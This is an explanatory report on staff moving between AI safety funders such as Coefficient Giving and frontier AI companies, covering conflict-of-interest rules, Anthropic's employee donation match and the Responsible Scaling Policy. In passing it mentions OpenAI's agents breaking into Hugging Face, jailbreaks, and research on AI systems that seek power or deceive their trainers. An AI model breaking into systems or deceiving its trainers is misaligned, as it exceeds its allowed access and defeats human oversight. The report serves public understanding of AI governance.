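# Staff moves between AI safety funders and frontier AI companies

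## Which grantmakers have joined AI companies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the largest funder of AI safety work, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Anthropic did not announce the hire. Fortune magazine reported it that February, after Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn profile (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*).

He is the most prominent person to have moved from directing charitable money toward reducing the dangers of AI to working for a company that builds it. Staff of these companies have also become donors, grantmakers and advisers to donors. Many people on both sides come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good. Some of them think the moves make AI safer because careful people end up where decisions are made. Critics think philanthropy is coming to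 depend on the companies it ought to watch. Others would accept the moves under strict rules.

### Funders, companies and grants

A safety funder is a foundation, fund or adviser that directs charitable money to reducing risks from AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, in San Francisco, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it changed its name because of its growing work for other donors, who gave more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025.

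Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Safety funders pay for some of the outside scrutiny of these companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

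A grantmaker investigates possible grants and recommends or decides them. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps. The grantmaker finds a promising person or group, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree that the idea is worth pursuing, the grantmaker investigates the planned work, the likely obstacles and what the applicant would do with grants of different sizes. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The grantmaker then sends a fuller write-up to a manager and the senior leadership, who often decide within two weeks. A legal stage follows, because the company that employs most of the staff generally does not pay grants itself. It recommends them to another body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which makes its own checks and pays. The grantmaker later asks for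 updates on the work, commonly every six months, and investigates again if the grant comes up for renewal.

The body that pays therefore formally makes the final decision, but in practice the grantmaker and the leadership do, since more than 99.5% of the grants they approve are funded. Certain senior staff also have a small pool for grants that skip the standard approval.

Grantmaking relies heavily on a few people's judgement, so their private ties can affect it. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* defines a conflict of interest as an actual or perceived conflict between someone's private interests and their official responsibilities. A person can have one without having done anything wrong or been biased. Grantmakers must keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that overlap with their grants, and update it at least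 once a year. The legal team then consults the leadership and recommends a remedy. Sometimes telling the other approvers is enough. In more serious cases, an independent reviewer looks at the grant or the grantmaker withdraws from it (recusal).

According to GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures*, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the board of GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities. The heads of two health organisations are trustees of the trust that selects some of Anthropic's directors. Amodei recuses herself from the GiveWell board's decisions about those two people and their organisations.

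Coefficient Giving's public summary of its policy also includes rules on gifts, board seats and trading shares. It includes no cooling-off period, a fixed time after leaving one post during which a person may not take a related one. A grantmaker discussing a job with an AI company would fall under the general duty to disclose possible conflicts early.

### Karnofsky's route to Anthropic

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. Its GiveWell Labs project grew into Open Philanthropy, which GiveWell says became independent in June 2017. Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021.

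In 2021 Open Philanthropy split the chief executive's job between Karnofsky and Alexander Berger. Berger took global health, farm animal welfare and several other causes. Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that he would keep overseeing grants on AI and biosecurity, so he was one of the people deciding where AI safety money went.

Karnofsky began to step back from Open Philanthropy on 8 March 2023, when he took a leave of absence and Berger ran the organisation alone. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that transformative AI might arrive within the decade, and that he might be more useful working on safety directly than making grants. He wanted to try working on safety standards, which are written expectations that AI companies will not build or release systems that systematic tests judge too risky. Some companies had already shown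 interest. He also said that he had always hoped to build several organisations rather than run one indefinitely. The change became permanent on 27 July, when Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* that he would stay on as Director of AI Strategy.

Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy on 29 April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (Berger, 2024) credited him with turning the organisation towards global catastrophic risks and raising its grants from a few million dollars a year to many hundreds of millions. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that his work no longer involved much grantmaking, that confusion about this was a significant problem, and that Open Philanthropy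 would be better off with less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions. He mentioned in particular that he was married to the president of a major AI company.

Karnofsky's wife is Daniela Amodei. According to his Carnegie Endowment profile, he had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Their connection is older than Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in late 2020. When Karnofsky announced his move to Carnegie, Moskovitz thanked her for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco about fourteen years earlier for his first meeting with the two donors. Mathews and Goldman add that Karnofsky once shared a home with her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and that the couple lived with him while they were engaged.

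Anthropic, then valued by its investors at $60 billion, hired Karnofsky as a "member of technical staff" under its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. He works mainly on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published policy on assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. At Carnegie, according to Harvard's *Holden Karnofsky*, he had written about the principles behind voluntary commitments of this kind. He described the Carnegie work as a continuation of what he had been doing for a year at Open Philanthropy.

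About 22 months passed between the start of Karnofsky's leave and his job at Anthropic, so he is a poor example of a grantmaker who leaves for a company in the middle of a grant decision. The gap does not remove the family tie, however, which existed while he still held a senior post at the funder.

He may still have been a director of Open Philanthropy when Anthropic hired him. When he left for Carnegie, he said he would remain on the board "at least for the time being". Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* does not list him on any of the current boards, but it is unclear when he stepped down.

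### Carlsmith, and the others who left

Joe Carlsmith came to Open Philanthropy from a doctoral programme in philosophy. Levine (2019), in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*, introduced him as a research analyst who had started in September 2018 and was studying how fast the capabilities of frontier AI systems would improve. He later led the "worldview investigations" team, which examined and wrote down the beliefs behind the organisation's choice of causes. He also wrote long reports on whether advanced AI systems would seek power and whether they might deceive the people training them. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic, where he thought he might be able to help most, to work on Claude's character and on the "constitution", the document describing how the company wants the model to think and behave.

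Carlsmith studied the reasons for giving to AI safety but did not run a portfolio of grants, so he influenced funding indirectly. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger said the gap between a good theoretical paper and an actual funding plan is large, and that he now needed researchers who could close it.

| Person | Old role | New role | Date | Deciding AI safety grants just before leaving? |
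|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Director of AI Strategy, Open Philanthropy | Visiting scholar, Carnegie Endowment | April 2024 | Little, by his own account; he had overseen them until his leave in March 2023 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Visiting scholar, Carnegie Endowment | Member of technical staff, Anthropic | January 2025 | No, though he may still have sat on the funder's board |
| Joe Carlsmith | Researcher and team leader, Open Philanthropy | Work on Claude's character and constitution, Anthropic | November 2025 | No; his post was in research |

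Neither Karnofsky nor Carlsmith moved directly from deciding AI safety grants to working at a frontier AI company. Karnofsky worked at Carnegie in between, and Carlsmith had been a researcher, not a grantmaker.

Catherine Olsson's career may be closer to what people usually mean by a revolving door, the movement of staff between overseers or funders and the industry they deal with. She was a research engineer at Google Brain and OpenAI before joining Open Philanthropy's AI team in January 2019, where, according to Levine, she interviewed applicants for a fellowship for doctoral students. A Lakeside School profile describes her as a grantmaker who funds technical research. LLMpeople's *Catherine Olsson*, an entry in a public directory of AI researchers, lists her at Anthropic and links to an author page on the company's site, but gives no date for the move. It is therefore hard to tell whether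 she went directly from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, or what grants she was handling at the time.

Other staff left funders without joining AI companies. Berger's letter names two more people who left in 2025 after long service on AI strategy, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra certainly decided grants, since she led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical safety research, according to *Ajeya Cotra*, her board profile at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Berger mentioned two research organisations, Forethought and METR, as good places for the kind of work the departing staff did, but didn't mention any company. Nick Beckstead, an early Open Philanthropy program officer, went on to run the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and later worked at policy nonprofits. Jacob Trefethen went from Coefficient Giving to the OpenAI Foundation, which owns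 a large stake in OpenAI but is itself a funder.

Few moves are confirmed, but there is some reason to expect more. Berger wrote that some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit consider safety work at a big AI company about as valuable as grantmaking, and could earn millions of dollars a year there. The funder will not match that, though it was considering changes to make its pay more competitive. Its 2026 job notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, also lists governance or policy work at a frontier AI company among the backgrounds its AI policy team particularly wants.

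Besides the handful of senior people who have moved between them, funders and AI companies share a supply of junior staff. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and Berger says its alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. He also disclosed in a footnote that his wife had just started work at MATS.

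### How much money the grantmakers direct

Coefficient Giving's teams for catastrophic risks expected to make about $1 billion in grants in 2026, a sum that covers both AI and biosecurity according to the job notice. This does not quite match a recruiting post from the same spring, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which gives a figure of roughly $1 billion for AI alone, all of it from Good Ventures, with more to come from other donors the staff advise. In March, Berger had been more cautious, warning that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 if his teams chose to build new organisations that could absorb more money later.

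Grants for technical AI safety research more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The AI governance and policy team directed over $140 million more in 2025.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, has the latest figures on Coefficient Giving's share of the whole field. Coefficient Giving's estimated total for 2025 is $400 million, a little over 70% of the total for all the funders in the digest. The $1 billion expected for 2026 is about 56%. The share drops because other funders are growing faster. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, goes from $60 million to an estimated $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation goes from nothing to $250 million.

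Those percentages are rough. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving includes only its published grants, some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and the 2026 figure counts the whole $1 billion as AI funding. If a quarter of it went to biosecurity, the share would be closer to 49%. In any of these cases, one organisation supplies around half of the field's money or more.

Few people handle Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding. About 70 staff work in the area, according to the digest. The job notice says that each grantmaker on the catastrophic-risk teams is responsible on average for more than $10 million a year, and that many direct over $50 million in their first year. The figures in the recruiting post are higher, at more than $30 million for a typical new AI grantmaker and plausibly over $100 million.

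According to the same post, when such a person is missing, the money usually sits in an account for another year. One commenter found this hard to believe and listed five organisations that could put an extra $10 million to good use right away. A member of the funder's staff answered that some groups want money from other sources, that some extra spending would do good but not enough to clear the funder's bar, and that some groups are waiting in a queue because nobody has time to review them. If the queue is as long as the staff say, losing a grantmaker to a company delays grants even when nobody has any complaint about that person's judgement.

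## How company staff become donors and grantmakers

Staff of frontier AI companies can influence where charitable money goes by donating their own shares, by advising on or distributing other people's money, or by taking a job at a foundation. Share donations now get most of the attention because Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 and has a generous scheme for employees who give stock to charity.

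### From pledge to grant at Anthropic

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which employees of private companies can seldom sell. Anthropic's staff got their first chance in February 2026, when the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Employees reportedly sold about $5 billion for themselves, while the rules limited sales from their charitable accounts to about $250 million, so nearly all the giving is still to come.

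The scheme begins when an employee pledges part of their equity to charity. The terms are in plan documents that Anthropic filed with its S-1, the registration statement a company submits to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports from those documents that about half of the staff take part. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the workforce at 5,300, so the scheme may have around 2,600 donors.

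One employee has written publicly that the pledge is legally binding and covers only charities that qualify under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which excludes political campaigns. The employee now thinks pledging may have been a mistake, because political giving might be worth more than the match and the tax advantages.

The shares go into a donor-advised fund, a kind of charitable account. The gift is irrevocable, and the donor can deduct it from taxable income immediately but recommend later which charities receive the money. Anthropic works with several providers of these accounts, including Daffy.

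Anthropic then matches the donation with shares of its own. In 2022 it advertised a 3-to-1 match, or three shares for each one the employee gives, on up to half of an employee's equity grant. People who joined from 2025 onwards reportedly get a 1-to-1 match on up to a quarter. The forum user akrolsmir asked in *akrolsmir's shortform* whether existing employees would keep the better terms, and an update in the thread confirmed that the match still applied to early staff.

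Anthropic pays the match in Class N stock. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares carry no votes but otherwise have almost the same rights as the Class A shares that the public can buy. They generally convert to Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity should get the same price for them as for Class A shares. The match costs Anthropic no cash, but it leaves other shareholders owning a smaller share of the company. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, noted that the company had included a non-cash expense for the giving in figures it showed prospective investors.

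After a listing, insiders may not sell their shares during a period called the lock-up. For most holders of Anthropic stock, it lasts up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, but it could end sooner once the company has published its first-quarter results. Pollard reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares before the spring.

Most of the money can become grants only after that, and even then donors don't have to hurry, because donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, told Pollard that he expects this younger generation to give more quickly than earlier ones. He sells the accounts, so he has some reason to be optimistic. David Callahan, the founder of the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly or not at all in the early years, partly because they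 are busy. Most Anthropic employees are not that rich, but they do have demanding jobs, and deciding where to give several million dollars takes time.

### What the match does to a $10 million holding

Suppose an early employee holds $10 million in shares and pledges half, the most that the 3-to-1 match covers. Anthropic adds $15 million in stock to the employee's $5 million, so charity gets $20 million. A later employee with the same holding can get a match on only a quarter of it. If this employee pledges $2.5 million, the company adds $2.5 million, and charity gets $5 million.

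The sum for charity is the holding multiplied by the fraction pledged and by one plus the match ratio. That gives 10 × 0.5 × 4 = 20 for the early employee and 10 × 0.25 × 2 = 5 for the later one. The newer terms halve both the fraction pledged and the match multiplier, so charity gets a quarter as much from the same holding. The table leaves out tax and assumes that the whole holding qualifies for the scheme.

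| | Early employee | Later employee |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | $10 million | $10 million |
| Pledge | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Donation match | $15 million | $2.5 million |
| Total for charity | $20 million | $5 million |
| Total for charity if the share price falls 20% | $16 million | $4 million |
| Employee keeps | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| Employee keeps if the share price falls 20% | $4 million | $6 million |

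The match is set in shares rather than dollars, so a fall in the share price reduces the value of charity's shares and the employee's by the same percentage. In the early employee's case, the fall costs charity $4 million and the employee $1 million. Someone who cares about both sums therefore has a much larger stake in Anthropic's share price than their private wealth alone would give them.

This lasts until the donor-advised fund sells. If it had sold half of the early employee's donated shares before the fall, charity would end up with $18 million instead of $16 million. But most donors can't make that choice during the lock-up. Anthropic closed its first day of trading at $97.17 and was at $87.64 two trading days later, according to Canelakes. A gift worth $20 million at that first close would have lost almost $2 million before the donor could act.

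Donations from AI company staff seem safer for charities than money from FTX, whose bankruptcy led to demands that recipients return their grants. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued to Transformer that nobody would claw back donations from legitimately earned equity even if the whole AI industry collapsed. The greater risk is that a charity hires people in expectation of a gift that turns out much smaller.

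### How much the staff may give

TechCrunch, a technology news site, estimated on the day of the listing that Anthropic's employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock. At $95 a share, these pledges would draw roughly $53 billion in matches. The total would be $76 billion, about nine times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014.

The two figures imply an average match of about 2.3 shares per share pledged, which would be expected if people on the 3-to-1 terms pledged about two thirds of the stock. A fairly small group of early employees may therefore have a large say over the money, even though half the company takes part.

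Guesses about how much staff will give have gone out of date quickly. When Anthropic was rumoured to be raising money at a $60 billion valuation, a rough calculation in the thread by akrolsmir put staff giving at $90 million a year before any match. Including the match, the total was $180 million at 1-to-1 and $360 million at 3-to-1. Anthropic later listed at about 25 times that valuation.

News reports often mention two other pools of Anthropic stock alongside the employees' pledges. One is the Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic announced the fund in October 2026 and put 846.8 million shares into it, or 5% of the total. The fund may support nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers affected by AI. Anthropic has given no timetable for spending it. The board may add another 2% of the company for each 50% rise in value above a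 baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the $83 offer price.

All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity, but Anthropic calls the pledges voluntary and revocable in its S-1, and the founders have not decided when to give or to whom. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledges at the price of the last private funding round. A month later, Pollard valued them at $112 billion. The second figure is higher because it uses the offer price, not because the founders pledged more.

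The table puts all four sums at the offer price of $83 a share, so that they can be compared.

| Pool | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pledges | About $20 billion | Legally binding, by one employee's account |
| Donation match | About $46 billion | Depends on the staff gifts |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | The company has already contributed the shares |
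| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable |

TechCrunch's widely quoted total of $156 billion is based on a price of $95 a share and includes everything in the table except the co-founders' pledges. On 23 November the same shares were worth about $144 billion. On 4 December Fortune reported that the stock was about 45% above its offer price, which would have made the shares worth nearly $200 billion.

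The founders also have to wait the longest to sell. Their lock-up lasts up to 365 days, though some of their shares may become free after about 180 days. A founder could become one of the largest donors in the world and still help to run a frontier AI company, because the founders would not lose control by giving their shares away. A special share gives them together 50.1% of the votes on most matters, although a separate trust appoints the majority of the board. According to Sataua, a founder keeps a say in how those votes are cast as long as they keep 2% of the Class A stock they had at the listing.

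Anthropic also gives cash, including $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but this counts as policy spending, not charity. Employees don't direct either sum through the donation scheme.

### Advising donors and granting other people's money

A donor with several million dollars and a full-time job may well want someone else to find the grants. Coefficient Giving invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, each of which covers one subject, such as AI safety or farm animal welfare. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services to donors interested in AI safety, according to Transformer. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving and that Longview has given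 to its publisher.

So far, Coefficient Giving has had the most success with outside donors in fields other than AI safety. It told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from them for global health and wellbeing over the last few years. Berger said in July 2026 that the organisation might grow a lot but he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

Coefficient Giving's founding donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also had a stake in Anthropic, where Moskovitz was an early investor. Pollard reports that they moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025, which a spokesperson said was to avoid profiting from it personally. Any further gains would go to the nonprofit.

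Many of the charities and advisers already know the potential donors socially. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Three of them were recruiters, so the company was looking for staff at an event where charities could look for donors. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have also signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities.

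Because of this closeness, every charity is tempted to approach Anthropic's staff on its own. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, treats this as a collective action problem. Each organisation can gain by making its own pitch, but if they all do so, employees face a crowd of fundraisers, some of whom may not be fully honest. The post raises the concern that this would damage the trust needed for donations to continue over many years. Advisers can help by comparing requests on a donor's behalf, but they also gain considerable influence if hundreds of busy employees rely on the same few advisers.

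Company researchers can also decide who gets grants without giving their own money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports people and small organisations working on risks to humanity's future, relies on fund managers who often have other jobs. Manifund, an online funding platform, gives people called regrantors a budget to grant at their own discretion. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has been both a Long-Term Future Fund manager and a Manifund regrantor.

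A researcher can be a regrantor without being rich or leaving the company. Regranting involves much less review than Coefficient Giving's usual process. The budgets are small by comparison, but a regrantor can act quickly on what they know about a researcher or project.

### Jobs at the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's staff can also move into philanthropy through the charity that controls their company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a $130 billion stake in the business, OpenAI Group. The foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

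Bret Taylor announced the foundation's first senior hires in the spring of 2026, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. Taylor chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company. He said the foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on disease research, the economic effects of AI, "AI resilience" and community programmes. It had already committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, with no deadline for spending it.

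Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the AI resilience programme. It covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on children and the safety of AI models, so his grants overlap with those of the safety funders more than anyone else's on the staff. In June 2026 he said the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Some of its money is for independent testing of AI models, so an OpenAI co-founder has a large part in choosing who gets paid to examine the industry's products, including OpenAI's.

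Anna Makanju also came from OpenAI, where she ran global policy and later global impact. She joined the foundation in April 2026 to lead its work with nonprofits and other funders. Her role involves less grantmaking than Zaremba's, since Inside Philanthropy describes her programme as mainly a way to give charities AI tools and training. Jeff Arnold, the director of operations, was also an early member of OpenAI.

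Jacob Trefethen oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving before moving to the foundation, which is tied to a frontier AI company. He now leads its work on life sciences and curing diseases. Neither job put him in charge of AI safety grants.

More grantmakers may come from the companies' safety teams. In its job notice for a *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the OpenAI Foundation asks for at least three years of experience in AI safety and suggests work on a safety or evaluations team as one possible background. The person hired will investigate possible grants, recommend them to the board and maintain relationships with other funders, independent researchers and AI companies' safety teams. The salary is between $220,000 and $300,000, which is good for a charity but far below what some candidates could earn at a large AI company.

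Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and contributed to a widely used method of training models on human judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing frontier models at the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This account of his career comes from the foundation's own announcement, which presents him favourably. He remains a government adviser but is recused from OpenAI matters.

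Christiano also sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews OpenAI's models and can require fixes or delays before a release. No outside safety funder has similar power. He and the committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. When Inside Philanthropy profiled the foundation's directors in June 2026, Kolter was the only one without a vote on the company's board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is also a director of the foundation.

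The overlap makes it hard to separate the funder from the company. If the programme officer wants to pay a nonprofit to test OpenAI's models, the recommendation goes to a board on which most members also govern OpenAI and one runs it. The directors may well approve the grant and welcome bad news from the testers, but an outsider would still struggle to tell whether they had turned down a tougher critic for business reasons.

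The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI, the company it oversees, because its endowment is a single stake that it cannot easily sell while OpenAI remains private. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public but said it had not decided when. If the stake fell 20% from its original value of $130 billion, the foundation would lose $26 billion, slightly more than its total commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. If the Safety and Security Committee delays an important model, the delay could reduce the money available for grants, including grants for AI safety.

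Taylor argues that the arrangement keeps the charity's mission at the centre of the company's decisions. The arrangement does give the OpenAI Foundation much more power over OpenAI than Coefficient Giving has over any company. But a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving whose spouse works at an AI company can leave a decision to colleagues, whereas the foundation has a stake in OpenAI whichever member of its staff handles the grant.

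## The case that these moves reduce AI risk

Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic were part of his reason for working there. In a July 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that nonprofits can offer neutrality, but that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, because he is married to Anthropic's president. He added that many groups outside the companies do excellent work on AI safety, and that he did not think everyone should follow him.

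His broader argument applies to people without such ties. He thinks some ways of reducing risk are open only to a company whose models are among the best. A few years earlier he had doubted that any company could stay at the frontier and still put safety first. By 2025 he thought Anthropic was doing both, though he warned that this might not last.

### What Karnofsky thinks a company can do

A company can make safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy. Its staff can try an idea on real products, find the many ways it breaks, and keep fixing it until it costs little. Karnofsky compares this to solar power, which needed a lot of research money before it could compete on its own merits. His example from Anthropic is Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it harder to "jailbreak" Claude, or trick it into giving help it should refuse.

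A company can also try out rules that regulators might later impose. Under a policy like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a company promises certain protections once its models reach certain capabilities. For example, if a model could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the company would have to make it hard to jailbreak. Lawmakers can more easily require something that companies already do. Karnofsky thinks voluntary measures will not be enough and that getting risk down to a low level will take government policy.

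The third benefit is evidence about how AI models behave. A company with a powerful, popular model can observe it in tests and in ordinary use, and can publish what it learns regardless of what its competitors do.

Karnofsky also expects competition for staff to help. He believes many of Anthropic's best people came because they wanted to work on safety. If a good safety record attracts talented people, the company can afford to spend more on safety, and competitors have a reason to improve their own records.

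### Would the race slow down without them?

Karnofsky thinks AI progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. He would welcome the extra time but expects the overall result would be worse, because the people left at the frontier would care less about the danger. Many critics see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer to go slower but none dares to do so alone, which would mean that people who join a frontier AI company are making the problem worse. Karnofsky thinks this misdescribes the industry, because too many of the competitors don't want to slow down at all.

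His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the prisoner's dilemma might have better described the situation around 2019, when there were few companies and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky partly agreed, but thought a mass withdrawal then would have caused only a moderate slowdown and that people would not have known how to use the time. The case for joining therefore depends on what the other companies would do, which is hard for outsiders to check. Karnofsky relies largely on what he hears from people in the industry.

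Wiblin also objected that the most reckless company might decide the outcome, however careful Anthropic was. Karnofsky agreed that this could happen if other companies never adopted Anthropic's measures. But if most powerful AI systems were reasonably safe, he expected them to usually contain the dangerous ones, much as police usually contain criminals despite having to follow more rules. Biological weapons are a harder case, because a single attacker could do enormous damage and defence is difficult.

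### The new Responsible Scaling Policy

The most concrete result of Karnofsky's time at Anthropic is version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he had pushed for the change since February 2025 and led the work on the new version.

Under the old policy, Anthropic implied that it would pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. Karnofsky thought some of the later requirements were out of reach, including protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft by hackers working for states. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would trigger these requirements within two years. If staff concluded that a model had reached those capabilities, the company might have to stop work,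 so there was heavy pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It drops the pause commitment but keeps the protections already in place. Anthropic must now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap (a list of safety goals meant to be ambitious but achievable) and a Risk Report every three to six months.

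Outside assessments are mixed. Williams and Freund, who analysed the change for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked it at first but became more positive. They value the Risk Reports because these also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, and because Anthropic has to explain why it went ahead. But they think that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The blogger Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments he argued for abandoning.

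Version 3.0 is good evidence that a former funder can have a lot of influence inside a company. It is weaker evidence that this influence reduces risk, because a company that cared only about profit would also have wanted the biggest change, which freed Anthropic from a promise that could have been extremely expensive.

Later changes support the policy more clearly. On 2 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention, though neither shows that risk has fallen. Later that month, the company allowed the trust that selects some of its directors to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. If the trust uses this power, Anthropic will no longer be the only one assessing its work.

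There is better evidence that other companies copy Anthropic's ideas. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's original 2023 policy, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. The forum user CA23 (2026) considers the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

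However, Karnofsky did not develop the idea as an employee of an AI company. He worked on it with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in 2023, the year he took leave from Open Philanthropy. Anthropic contributed by adopting it first and showing that a company could work with it.

### Why Carlsmith went

Carlsmith (2025) made a more hesitant case in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He wrote that his work on Claude's constitution might not matter much, because the greatest danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, and better instructions would do little to help with that. He thought the job was worth trying anyway, partly because he had written about AI companies from a distance for years and wanted to see how they work.

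He then considered whether Anthropic does more harm than good. It may intensify the race, bring dangerous AI sooner and release risky systems of its own. But a frontier AI company is also unusually well placed to set good standards for the industry, study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and judges that the benefits outweigh the harm. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this thought experiment can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else, and he is less sure of his answer than he would like to be.

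Carlsmith was also wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing when it would badly hurt the business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since listed steps that he says were costly, including support for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and strong safeguards against biological misuse. None of these steps amounts to giving up the company's place at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that they cost the company a lot, but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

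Carlsmith argues that it could be right for him to work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good. Someone who joins a harmful organisation normally strengthens what it is doing, but he argues that their own work may do enough good to outweigh this. He thinks the safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, for example, are right to work at Anthropic. This argument makes his decision less dependent on a judgement of the whole company, but also harder for others to assess, since almost any employee could claim to be an exception.

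Some people think the priority should be to restrain AI development, and that this is best done from outside the companies. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but he thinks people also need to learn how to make advanced AI safe, since a pause is meant to give them time to do that. A company can also help with restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

### Too many safety people in one place

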